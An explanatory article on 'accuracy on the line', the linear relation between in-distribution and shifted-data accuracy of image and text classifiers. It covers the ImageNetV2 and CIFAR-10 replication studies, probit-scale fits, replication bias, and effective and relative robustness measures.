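# Accuracy on the line: how far performance on familiar data predicts performance on shifted data

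## Distribution shift and how to read a plot of two accuracies

Accuracy on the line is an empirical pattern in machine learning. Researchers train many models on one dataset, then test each model on unseen examples from the same source and on examples from a different source. When they plot one accuracy against the other, after a standard rescaling, the models often fall close to a single straight line. The name comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), who found the pattern on photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, and also reported datasets where it does not hold.

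The regularity matters in practice because people seldom use a model on exactly the kind of data it learned from. A hospital may adopt a tissue classifier that another hospital developed on its own slides, or an agency may run last year's satellite software on this year's images. Checking the model on the new data requires new labels, which take money and expert time to produce. Much of that checking is unnecessary if the model's accuracy on the old data determines its accuracy on the new data, but otherwise a good test result can be badly misleading.

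### ImageNet and its second test set

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs. For most of the 2010s, it was among the most prestigious benchmarks for image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. The version in common use dates from 2012 and has 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 categories, such as English foxhounds and nails. To build a classifier, a developer picks an architecture and runs an optimization algorithm that adjusts its parameters to minimize the average error on the training images. This is called standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), and the term excludes methods that add something specifically to make the model robust. The developer then measures how often the model's top answer is right on the validation images, which were not used to fit the parameters.

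In statistical terms, each source of data is a probability distribution over pairs of an image and a label, and a dataset is a sample from that distribution. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is a model's accuracy on held-out data from the same source as its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on the same task with data from a different source. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

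Even a small shift can matter. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid any shift by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet's validation set as closely as they could. They searched the photo site Flickr for each category, mostly among pictures from the year after the original collection ended, and gathered 208,145 candidates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at grids of 48 images and marked the ones that showed the category, with at least ten workers per image. The grids also included original validation images, so the team could measure how often workers picked the old images of each category and draw ten new images per category with a matching spread of pick rates. The team then checked every image and replaced those that were mislabeled or near-duplicates. The resulting dataset, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

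Models scored roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet test. ResNet-152, a widely used network, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. With 10,000 images, chance moves a score by only about one point either way, so it cannot explain the drop.

Another possible explanation was that models had adapted to the old test set, because researchers had spent years tuning them against the same 50,000 validation images. In that case the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have gained little on the new images. Recht and colleagues instead found that each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with slightly more than a point on the new one. They acknowledge that this test would miss a tuning effect that lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount. Their leading explanation was a shift in the distribution of images, and a further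 experiment supported it. They drew another test set from the same pool of candidates, using only the images that workers picked most often. On that set the models scored on average 2.1 points above their original accuracy, compared with 11.8 points below it on the matched set. Both sets come from the same website and went through the same review for wrong labels, so the 14-point difference came from how the images were filtered.

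ImageNet validation accuracy can be treated as ID accuracy with little harm, although the validation set could strictly be called out of distribution because it comes almost entirely from Flickr, while the training images come from several search engines. Recht and colleagues checked whether this difference matters by retraining a ResNet-50 network five times, each time holding out a different part of the training data. The right label was among the network's top five guesses for about 92.6% of the held-out training images, 92.5% of the validation images and 84.7% of ImageNetV2.

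ImageNetV2 seems to make the pictures somewhat harder for models, though the researchers involved could not say exactly how. Other shifts break a specific pattern that a model depends on, such as a link between the label and a spurious feature. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a spurious feature as an attribute with no causal bearing on the label that correlates strongly with it in training, but whose correlation shrinks or reverses at test time. In experiments for *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), researchers trained a detector on buses and trucks and varied how closely vehicle color tracked category. As they raised that setting from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks in familiar data rose by 4.2% while the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%, so a plot of one against the other would slope downward.

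### What a distance between distributions guarantees

Learning theory had an answer to how far apart two accuracies can be well before anyone plotted these lines. In the form that Miller and colleagues give, it is an inequality:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here f is the model, D the training distribution, D′ the shifted one, and d a distance between them. One choice for d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any one event. The bound holds for this distance because a correct answer by the model is an event, so its probability differs by at most d between D and D′. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a version that treats inputs and labels separately. In their version, error on D′ is at most error on D, plus a distance between the two input distributions,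 plus a term for how much the labeling rules differ.

Suppose the distance is 0.2. A model with 76% ID accuracy may then have any OOD accuracy from 56% to 96%, and a model with 85% may have any from 65% to 100%. On a plot with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, the inequality allows a band that extends 20 percentage points above and below the diagonal. Models within this band could form a rising line, a shapeless cloud, or a falling line, with the 85% model at 66% OOD accuracy and the 76% model at 90%. The inequality limits each model's drop separately and doesn't relate one model's drop to another's.

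A sharper estimate of the distance would not help much. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% on ImageNet to 44.0% on ImageNetV2, so any valid distance for this pair is at least about 0.125, and the band is at least about 25 points tall. Miller and colleagues point out that such a bound makes OOD accuracy predictable only when the distance is close to zero, which forces the two accuracies to be nearly equal, whereas they observed a tight line well away from equality.

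Ben-David and colleagues criticized the total variation distance because it cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions and because it counts differences on every set of inputs, including sets that have nothing to do with the errors of the models under study. They replaced it with a distance that considers only the sets on which two classifiers of a given class could disagree, and that can be estimated from unlabeled data. The new upper bound on error is more useful, but it still applies to only one model at a time.

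A common way to gauge the distance between two data sources is to train a classifier to tell them apart. Recht and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images for which they had also collected a second test set. Their best network named the source correctly 53.1% of the time, slightly better than guessing, although ordinary classifiers were between 3 and 15 percentage points less accurate on the second set. A shift that is hard to detect can therefore lower accuracy considerably, though they had only 3,200 images to train the network on, and a stronger detector might do better.

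### One point per model

Miller and colleagues train a set of models on data from D, varying factors such as the architecture, the amount of data and the random seed. They measure each model's accuracy on one test set from D and one from D′, then plot the model as a point with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. A study's testbed is the collection of models evaluated on the same pair of test sets.

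A model on the diagonal scores equally well on both test sets, so it loses no accuracy to the shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted the ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracies of 78 models with standard training, and all of them lie below the diagonal. The diagonal is a fair target here because people label the two sets of pictures about equally well. We couldn't expect a model to reach it if the new pictures were unrecognizable or had wrong labels.

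The height of the fitted line at a given ID accuracy is the OOD accuracy typical of models that score that well. Taori and colleagues call a model's height above the line its effective robustness. The usual measure of how well the line fits is R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means every point lies on the line, and 0 means the line does no better than guessing the average OOD accuracy for every model. For ImageNetV2, Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.996 across 219 models.

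R² depends on how widely the models' accuracies are spread. Scatter that looks negligible among models ranging from 35% to 83% would hide the trend among models within a point of each other. R² also has no sign, so it can be as high for a falling line as for a rising one. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting OOD performance, includes one case where a few outliers produced a high R² despite a poor ranking, one where a strong relation went in the wrong direction, and one where R² was low although the ranking was nearly right. Its main measure is therefore rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models.

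### The probit scale

Recht and colleagues first fitted a line to the raw percentages. For ImageNetV2 it was

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The slope means that a model one point better on the old set is typically 1.11 points better on the new one. The intercept, −20.2%, is the height of the line where old accuracy is zero. Accuracy can't be negative, but the line falls below zero for any model that scores under about 18% on the old set. Any sloping straight line eventually leaves the range from 0% to 100%, so on raw axes the trend has to bend somewhere if the models differ enough.

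The usual remedy is to stretch the axes with the probit. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left, written Φ⁻¹ because it is the inverse of the curve's cumulative distribution function Φ. An accuracy of 50% has probit 0, 84.1% has probit 1, 97.7% has probit 2, and the probit goes to infinity as accuracy approaches 100%. The step from 50% to 60% covers 0.25 units, and the step from 89% to 99% covers 1.10. The wider spacing at high accuracy makes sense because the same ten-point gain removes a larger share of a model's errors there, ten elevenths compared with a fifth. Taori and colleagues use the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which has much the same shape.

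A straight line on probit axes has the formula

OOD accuracy = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept)

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted the line to 50 pretrained ImageNet models and obtained a slope of 0.946, an intercept of −0.309 and an R² of 0.997. For a model with 76% ID accuracy, the conversion goes as follows.

1. Take the probit of the ID accuracy: Φ⁻¹(0.76) = 0.706.
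2. Apply the line: 0.946 × 0.706 − 0.309 = 0.359.
3. Convert back: Φ(0.359) = 0.640, or about 64%.

A model with 85% accuracy on the familiar data has a probit of 1.036. The line gives 0.946 × 1.036 − 0.309 = 0.671, and Φ(0.671) = 0.749, so the predicted accuracy on the shifted data is about 75%.

The table sets both lines beside accuracies that Recht and colleagues measured. Fisher vectors are an image-recognition method from before deep networks took over.

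| Model | ID accuracy (%) | Measured OOD accuracy (%) | Raw line (%) | Probit line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 62.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 43.9 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 25.1 |

The raw and probit lines perform about equally well among the stronger networks. For Fisher vectors, the raw line is off by more than five points and the probit line by one. Both lines were fitted only to neural networks, so Fisher vectors are equally far outside the data for both.

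On probit axes the intercept makes sense. A probit of zero is 50%, so an intercept of −0.309 means that a model that is right half the time on ImageNet should be right about 38% of the time on ImageNetV2. The slope is no longer a fixed ratio between percentage-point gains. Although it is below 1 here, the line predicts that a nine-point gain on ImageNet, from 76% to 85%, becomes a gain of almost eleven points on ImageNetV2. This is because the ImageNetV2 accuracies are closer to 50%, where a probit unit covers more percentage points.

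### Ranking, prediction and gap

People draw three different conclusions from a plot like this, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

If the line rises and the points lie close to it, models largely keep their ranking, so the best model on ID data is also the best choice for the shifted data, whatever the slope and intercept. Models with similar ID accuracy can still change places. PNASNet-large had the highest ImageNet score in the 2019 testbed but came third on ImageNetV2, where the top model was one that had trailed it by 0.4 points on ImageNet. On some data, the ID ranking gives little guidance. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies datasets pooled from several sources, where the shift is a change in how labels are distributed across those sources. Five training runs with different random seeds showed no strong correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on the worst-performing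 subgroup.

Predicting OOD accuracy as a number requires the line's slope and intercept. Fitting them directly takes labeled OOD data, which, as Baek and colleagues point out, is usually unavailable. A line fitted to one shift does not carry over to another. For CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial snow, Baek and colleagues found a slope of 0.762 and an intercept of −0.289, so an ID accuracy of 85% corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 69%, while the ImageNetV2 line gives 75%.

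A better model can have a larger gap between its two accuracies. Taori and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under the shift and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both test sets but loses almost three times as many points. On the ImageNetV2 line, the gap narrows as models improve, from 12 points at 76% ID accuracy to 10 points at 85%, and it would be about 2 points at 99% if the line held that far. However, the ratio of the error rate on the new images to the error rate on the old ones rises, from 1.5 for the 76% model to 1.7 for the 85% model, and it would be nearly 3 for a 99% model.

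## Large model comparisons that found a linear trend

The first linear trends came from studies of whether years of tuning against the same test sets had inflated models' scores, a problem known as adaptive overfitting. One way to check is to collect a new test set using the original procedure and evaluate published models on both sets.

### Re-collecting CIFAR-10

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) ran this check on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million web pictures filed under about 75,000 nouns. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy there, so the team could look up its noun. The most common noun in the airplane class was "stealth bomber", so a new test set full of airliners would have been a different task.

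The team kept the 25 most common nouns in each class. One researcher took the role of the original student labelers, looked through the existing images for each noun and picked about 9,000 suitable new ones. Another researcher threw out any that were unclear or broke the original labeling rules. The team then drew about 2,000 images in the original proportions and removed near-duplicates of old images. They didn't run any classifier on the new images until the set was final.

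All 30 models did worse on the new images. Typical versions of VGG and ResNet, two widely used network designs, fell from about 93% to 85% accuracy, and the best model fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. Retuning the standard training settings recovered only about 0.6 points. However, the models' ranking barely changed, and their new accuracies were close to a linear function of the old ones. The same team's 2019 study, which added ImageNetV2, found a similarly stable ranking and near-linear relationship on both benchmarks.

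### The case against overfitting

Recht and colleagues split the drop of any one model into three parts:

A_S − A_S′ = (A_S − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_S′)

A_S is the model's accuracy on the old test set, and A_D is its accuracy on the distribution that set was drawn from. The primed terms are the same quantities for the new test set. The adaptivity gap, A_S − A_D, is the part of the old score that comes from tuning to the old test examples. The distribution gap, A_D − A_D′, comes from a real difference between the two distributions. The rest of A_S − A_S′ is A_D′ − A_S′, the sampling error, which is small for test sets of this size.

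The researchers couldn't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap using a single model's drop, so they again checked whether the plot flattened among the newest models. The CIFAR-10 plot, like the ImageNet one, did not flatten. A standard ResNet trailed the best model of 2018 by about 4 points on the old images and by about 8 on the new ones. The 2019 study fitted a line with a slope of 1.69 to the raw CIFAR-10 percentages.

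That slope makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is. Accuracies near 100% have little room to differ, so a shift that was equally hard for every model would also give a slope above 1 on raw percentages. The best model in the 2019 study scored 98.4% on the old images and 95.5% on the new ones, and a simple method called random features scored 85.6% and 73.1%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of about 1.0. By that measure, the better model's lead was about the same on both sets of images, which still rules out overfitting that would make progress on the benchmark illusory.

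Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why years of reusing test sets did so little harm. Researchers may interact with a test set in a limited way, much as in the Ladder, an algorithm designed to protect machine learning competitions from overfitting. Or standard training may produce models so similar that few could score well on the test set by luck. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favor either explanation, though they noticed that convolutional networks, the main type of image model at the time, shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10.

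Testing for overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount would require new examples from exactly the same source as the old ones. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from 1994, came close to providing them. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest went missing. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the other 50,000 from the archive of scanned handwriting that MNIST draws on. They adjusted their image-processing code until it reproduced the known training digits almost pixel for pixel, then applied it to the missing test digits. To check the result, they tested a small network called LeNet-5, which misclassified 0.82% of the released test digits and 0.81% of their reconstructions.

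| Method | Error on the 10,000 released digits (%) | Error on the 50,000 lost digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbors | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Best model tested (an ensemble) | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Every method did worse on the lost digits, by less than half a percentage point. Some of this drop may come from tuning to the released digits. But k-nearest neighbors has essentially one number to tune and its error also rose, so the released digits may just happen to be slightly easier. The methods rank in nearly the same order on both sets, apart from close pairs such as VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

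Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to researchers comparing models on the same test digits. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. The margin of error on each rate, after allowing for 50 experiments on the same test set, is about half a percentage point, which is too wide to show which classifier is better. But if only the first classifier misreads 40 of the digits and only the second misreads 10 others, that split alone is strong evidence that the second is better. They calculate that this conclusion would hold at 95% confidence even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons. A reused test set can therefore remain useful for ranking models long after its absolute error rates have become unreliable.

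The same check on text gave a similar result. In the SQuAD benchmark, a system answers a question by marking a span of words in a Wikipedia passage. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, had crowdworkers write new questions on 48 further Wikipedia articles, then tested more than 100 systems from the public leaderboard on them. Scores on the new questions differed from the old ones by 1.5 points on average. The fitted line had a slope of 0.92 and an R² of 0.99, and the trend did not flatten among the best systems. Scores dropped more only when the passages came from other sources, such as Amazon reviews.

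### Statistical bias in ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2's makers matched new images to old ones by pick rate, which they estimated from only about ten workers per image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that matching on such a noisy estimate makes the new images harder than the old ones, even if the noise is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it. The other new test sets don't have this problem.

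They give an analogy with coins. One pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, and the other holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. The kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of their future flips will be tails. Similarly, ImageNet's images had already passed a filter for recognizability, while the new candidates came from a mostly unfiltered pool. If seven or eight out of ten workers picked an image, luck is more likely to explain that count for a new candidate than for an ImageNet image.

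A simple model illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose true pick rates follow a Beta(α+1, β) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(α, β) distribution, which is shifted toward lower rates, in the candidate pool. If n workers judge each image, a share n/(n+α+β) of the matched set is distributed like ImageNet and the rest like the unfiltered pool, so no finite number of workers removes the bias completely. With α = β = 2, the ImageNet-like share is 71% for ten workers and 91% for 40.

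Engstrom and colleagues then collected new judgments from 40 workers per image. The average pick rate was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although ImageNetV2 had been two points ahead in the original measurements. They also found signs of the bias in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14.

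To find out how much of the drop came from the bias, they estimated what models would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true pick rates as ImageNet's. Reweighting by the new measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. They then fitted a statistical model of the noise in those measurements, which brought the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. This last estimate depends on the shapes they assumed for the underlying distributions, though a different correction gave a similar 4.6. The true remainder may be smaller still, because they left out some sources of bias, such as workers who pick more images than others regardless of content.

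The reanalysis changes the explanation of the drop more than it changes the line. Recht and colleagues had already shown that models do much better on images that workers pick more often, and the reanalysis indicates that most of the drop comes from a difference in pick rates between the two test sets. Because ImageNetV2 is somewhat harder than the original test set, much of the drop is not evidence that models would do worse on a faithful copy of the original. The corrected accuracies still follow a line, with a slope of 1.01 ± 0.09 instead of 1.13 ± 0.05. The ImageNet results therefore no longer show that gains on the original test set come with larger gains on new images, though there is still no clear sign that the gains are smaller. The correction doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, where Recht's team matched images by noun instead of by noisy pick rates.

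### More than 3,000 models

The replications kept most things the same by design, which might have produced the linear trend. In 2021, Miller and colleagues looked for linear trends under larger shifts and with a wider range of models. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models, tested each one on data from both, and plotted the two accuracies on probit axes.

For "Accuracy on the Line," researchers trained more than 3,000 models, 1,895 of them on CIFAR-10. They also tested many models at intermediate stages of training, which brought the total to about 100,000 evaluations. The models included dozens of neural network designs as well as older methods that work directly on pixel values, such as random forests, nearest neighbors and logistic regression.

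The table lists their main positive results. CINIC-10 and STL-10 are benchmarks that share classes with CIFAR-10 but take their images from ImageNet. FMoW contains satellite images, and iWildCam contains wildlife photos taken by automatic cameras. In YCB-Objects, a model predicts the position and orientation of an object in a computer-generated scene.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² on probit axes | Models |
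|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (the replication by Recht and colleagues) | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (a later replication with other labelers) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
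| YCB-Objects | Same objects on new background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW, 2002–2013 | FMoW, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The older methods lie on the same lines as the neural networks in the CIFAR-10 replications. A nearest-neighbor classifier labels an image by finding the most similar training images. It has no layers and no gradual training, so it is hard to attribute the pattern to a peculiarity of deep networks. The older methods also widen the range of accuracies, which tends to raise R². The probit scale matters most when the range is wide. For ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2, R² rises from 0.98 on raw percentages to almost exactly 1 on probit axes.

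FMoW is the most persuasive row for practical use because real users would encounter this kind of shift. Models learn to identify the use of a building or piece of land, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge, from images taken up to 2013, and are then tested on images taken several years later. The trend holds for both average accuracy and accuracy in a model's worst of five world regions, usually Africa. Miller and colleagues left out models with less than 10% ID accuracy to reduce noise, so the line doesn't cover very weak models.

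The iWildCam scores follow a line much less closely. Among models trained from scratch, the ID score explains only about half of the variation in scores at new camera locations. The metric is macro F1, which averages over species and gives rare animals as much weight as common ones, and many species have ten or fewer test images. Some of the scatter must come from these small samples, but the plot alone can't show how much. The pretrained models also follow a different line from the others.

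The study also reports cases where the linear trend fails, chiefly tissue slides from a new hospital and CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise. It cites similar trends that others found in object detection and magnetic resonance imaging, so the pattern isn't confined to classification.

### Changing the settings, the training time and the amount of data

A linear trend across many different models does not show what happens when a developer changes one thing about a model. Miller and colleagues tested three common changes on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-10.2 as the shifted data, and checked whether the altered models stayed on the line already fitted to the full testbed. They used a weak type of model (ridge regression on pixel values), a middling one (random features) and a strong one (a ResNet).

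The ResNets had between 18 and 101 layers and learning rates from 0.00001 to 10, and the random-features models had between one and 16,384 features. To study training time, the team trained ResNets for 350 passes through the data and tested them after every pass. To study the amount of data, they trained all three types of model on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 images (2% to 80% of the training set).

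In each experiment the models moved along the line, with an R² of 0.99. A ResNet stopped early and one trained on fewer images should therefore have about the same OOD accuracy if their ID accuracies match. Results were similar with CINIC-10 and artificial fog as the shifted data. On FMoW, R² was above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for the worst region.

Under these shifts, more training data from the old source improves accuracy on the new source, but only by as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicts. Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 40,000 CIFAR-10 images makes a model more accurate on both sources but no less sensitive to the shift. Training data from a different source can have a different effect, as it does for some pretrained models.

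### The correlation property

Miller and colleagues turned these observations into a claim that further experiments could refute. They say that a pair of distributions D and D′ and a family of models have the α-approximate correlation property if every model f in the family satisfies

|γ(acc_D(f)) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ α

where γ is an increasing function that is the same for all the models. The function γ predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, and α is the largest error allowed. Unlike the classical bound, which limits the distance between a model's two accuracies, this property limits a model's distance from the trend. The drop can be large as long as it is predictable.

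They conjecture that the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 has this property for all models given standard training on CIFAR-10, with α equal to one percentage point and γ equal to the probit line. They suggest the same for the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, for FMoW, and for similar shifts.

The conjecture is a much stronger claim than a high R². It covers every model in the family, including ones nobody has trained yet, whereas R² summarizes the scatter of the models in the testbed and can be very high even if a few of them miss the line by several points. The conjecture also concerns accuracy on the full distributions, which a test set of 2,000 images measures only roughly. If it is true, two models with the same ID accuracy can differ by at most two points on the shifted data. In the 2018 replication, the network ShakeDrop scored 96.9% on CIFAR-10 and 92.3% on the new images, while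 the network DARC scored 96.6% and 89.5%. Their scores on the new images differ by 2.8 points, of which the slope of the line explains about half a point. The remaining gap is just over the limit, but each new score is uncertain by more than a point, so the pair doesn't refute the conjecture.

The restriction to standard training is necessary because it is easy to build a model that breaks the trend. One way is to make a good classifier answer at random on some share of the images. As that share grows, the two accuracies fall along a line that is straight in raw percentages but curved on probit axes. If ResNet-152 guessed at random half the time, it would score about 39% on ImageNet and 34% on ImageNetV2. The probit line given earlier predicts about 29% on ImageNetV2, so the altered model would be well above the line even though it is useless. Miller and colleagues knew of no other model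 that departed substantially from the trends on these shifts. They thought the conjecture might plausibly hold for all "useful" models trained only on ID data, but they could not find a satisfactory definition of "useful".

### Limits of comparing models

The models in these studies are a convenience sample. The researchers mostly took designs and code from public repositories, and those designs had survived because they did well on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Many of the 1,060 models behind the CIFAR-10.2 line are close relatives, so they provide far fewer than 1,060 independent tests. Recht and colleagues noticed that models shared errors, as one would expect from such a sample. Nearest neighbors and random forests make the sample more varied, but they were trained on the same images and labels as the networks. The existing results don't rule out that a new training method could pick up different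 features and produce models that fall off the line.

A trend across models also doesn't show how a particular change will affect a particular model. The experiments on settings, training time and data quantity show this for three kinds of change and a handful of shifts. In the 2018 CIFAR-10 replication, the effects of Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, fit the trend less consistently. Adding it to a wide ResNet raised accuracy by about 1 point on the old images and 2.2 on the new ones, as the trend predicts. Adding it to a stronger network called Shake-Shake raised accuracy by only 0.12 points on the old images but by about 1.5 on the new ones, where the trend predicts roughly a quarter of a point. The extra gain is about 25 images out of 2,000, so it could be chance, but a developer who looked only at the old test set would have seen almost no benefit from the change.

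This problem is most serious when the candidates have nearly equal ID accuracy. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 vision transformers, a newer type of image network, on eight shifted versions of ImageNet. The models came from three large "supernets", single trained networks that contain many smaller ones, with 1,000 drawn from each. Within a supernet, ID accuracy varied by at most 2.25 points, while accuracy on ImageNet-D, a set of difficult synthetic pictures, varied by 8 to 10 points. ID accuracy predicted the ranking poorly on seven of the eight shifts, and the models with the best ID accuracy for their size were generally not the best on shifted data.

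These results don't overturn the earlier linear trends, which span a far wider range of accuracies. The transformers within each supernet also share weights, so they are even less independent than the models in an ordinary testbed. But developers usually choose among candidates with similar accuracies, as Ho and colleagues did, and a line fitted to a decade of models is little help in choosing between them. In their comparison, embedding dimension, the number of values used to represent each patch of an image, mattered more than most architectural choices, and networks with a larger one generally did better on shifted data.

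A fitted trend can help explain why one group of models does better than another. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that continuously varies the strength of nuisance changes to images, found that larger models lost less accuracy under these shifts. Larger models also had higher ID accuracy, so their size might have had no separate benefit. The researchers therefore computed the correlation between size and OOD accuracy with ID accuracy held fixed. In one family of vision transformers, DeiT3, it was −0.358, so the larger models did no better on shifted images than their higher ID accuracy would predict.

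## Effective robustness: measuring a model against the trend

Effective robustness is a model's height above the trend line, and it is used to judge the model's robustness separately from its general accuracy. Two simpler measures, OOD accuracy and the drop from ID to OOD accuracy, can each make an ordinary model look robust.

In the earlier example from Taori and colleagues, one hypothetical model falls from 80% to 75% accuracy under the shift, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second has higher OOD accuracy by only one point, although it started ten points ahead. Ranking models by OOD accuracy therefore conflates robustness with better classification in general.

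Ranking by the drop in accuracy favors the first model, but it would also favor a program that guesses at random, which has no drop. The drop also changes along the trend line, as it does for ImageNetV2, so two models that do exactly as well as their ID accuracy predicts can have different drops.

### Height above the line

Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

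where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the OOD accuracy expected of a standard model with ID accuracy x. They fit β as a straight line on logit axes and convert its prediction back to an accuracy, so ρ is in percentage points. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

Suppose the two hypothetical models were tested on the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. The probit line given earlier predicts 68.7% for the 80% model and 81.7% for the 90% model. The first would have an effective robustness of about +6 points and the second about −6. On a shift whose line is lower, both models could have positive effective robustness.

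The fit includes only standard models, meaning those trained in the standard way on the 1,000-class ImageNet data. Adding robust models would pull the line toward them and lower their measured effective robustness. The zero point is therefore a convention that depends on which standard models were in the testbed.

Those ordinary models also vary in effective robustness, so a small score doesn't mean much. On ImageNetV2, two ResNet-50 networks with standard training have effective robustness of −0.77 and −0.36 points, and GoogLeNet, an early network, has +1.01. A new method that scores half a point above the line falls within this range.

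### Relative robustness

A model can be above the line and still be worse than the model it came from. To catch this, Taori and colleagues added a second measure, relative robustness:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here f is the original model and f′ is the same model with a robustness intervention, such as a new training method. Relative robustness is the change in OOD accuracy from f to f′.

The earlier trick of mixing random guesses into a good classifier's answers shows why effective robustness isn't enough. For the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, Baek and colleagues fitted a probit line with a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287. A model on this line with 90% ID accuracy has about 75.7% OOD accuracy. If we replace a share of its answers with random guesses among the ten classes, those guesses will be right 10% of the time on either test set.

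| Share of random answers | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Line's prediction (%) | Effective robustness (points) | Relative robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 70.0 | 59.3 | 54.6 | +4.7 | −16 |
| Half | 50.0 | 42.9 | 38.7 | +4.2 | −33 |
| Three quarters | 30.0 | 26.4 | 24.5 | +1.9 | −49 |
| All | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 | −0.2 | −66 |

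When half its answers are random, the model is about 4 points above the line, even though its accuracy has fallen sharply on both the familiar and the shifted data. Its relative robustness of −33 points shows this drop.

Relative robustness has the opposite weakness. It is positive when training on more images from the original source raises OOD accuracy, even though the gain is no more than the trend predicts on the shifts that Miller and colleagues tested. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful intervention should improve both measures. This requirement excludes the guessing model and any method that only improves accuracy in general.

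### Results for 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions to find out which interventions pass. These included standard models, 86 models with a robustness intervention, and 30 trained on much more data. The interventions were mainly altered training images, changes to the network's architecture, and adversarial training, in which a model learns from images modified to fool it.

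The test conditions included synthetic shifts, which modify existing images with noise, blur or simulated weather, and natural shifts, which use unmodified pictures. Four of the natural shifts compare ImageNet with ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (objects photographed in a variety of scenes), and still frames from two video collections. The standard models follow a line on all four, with R² between 0.83 and 1.00.

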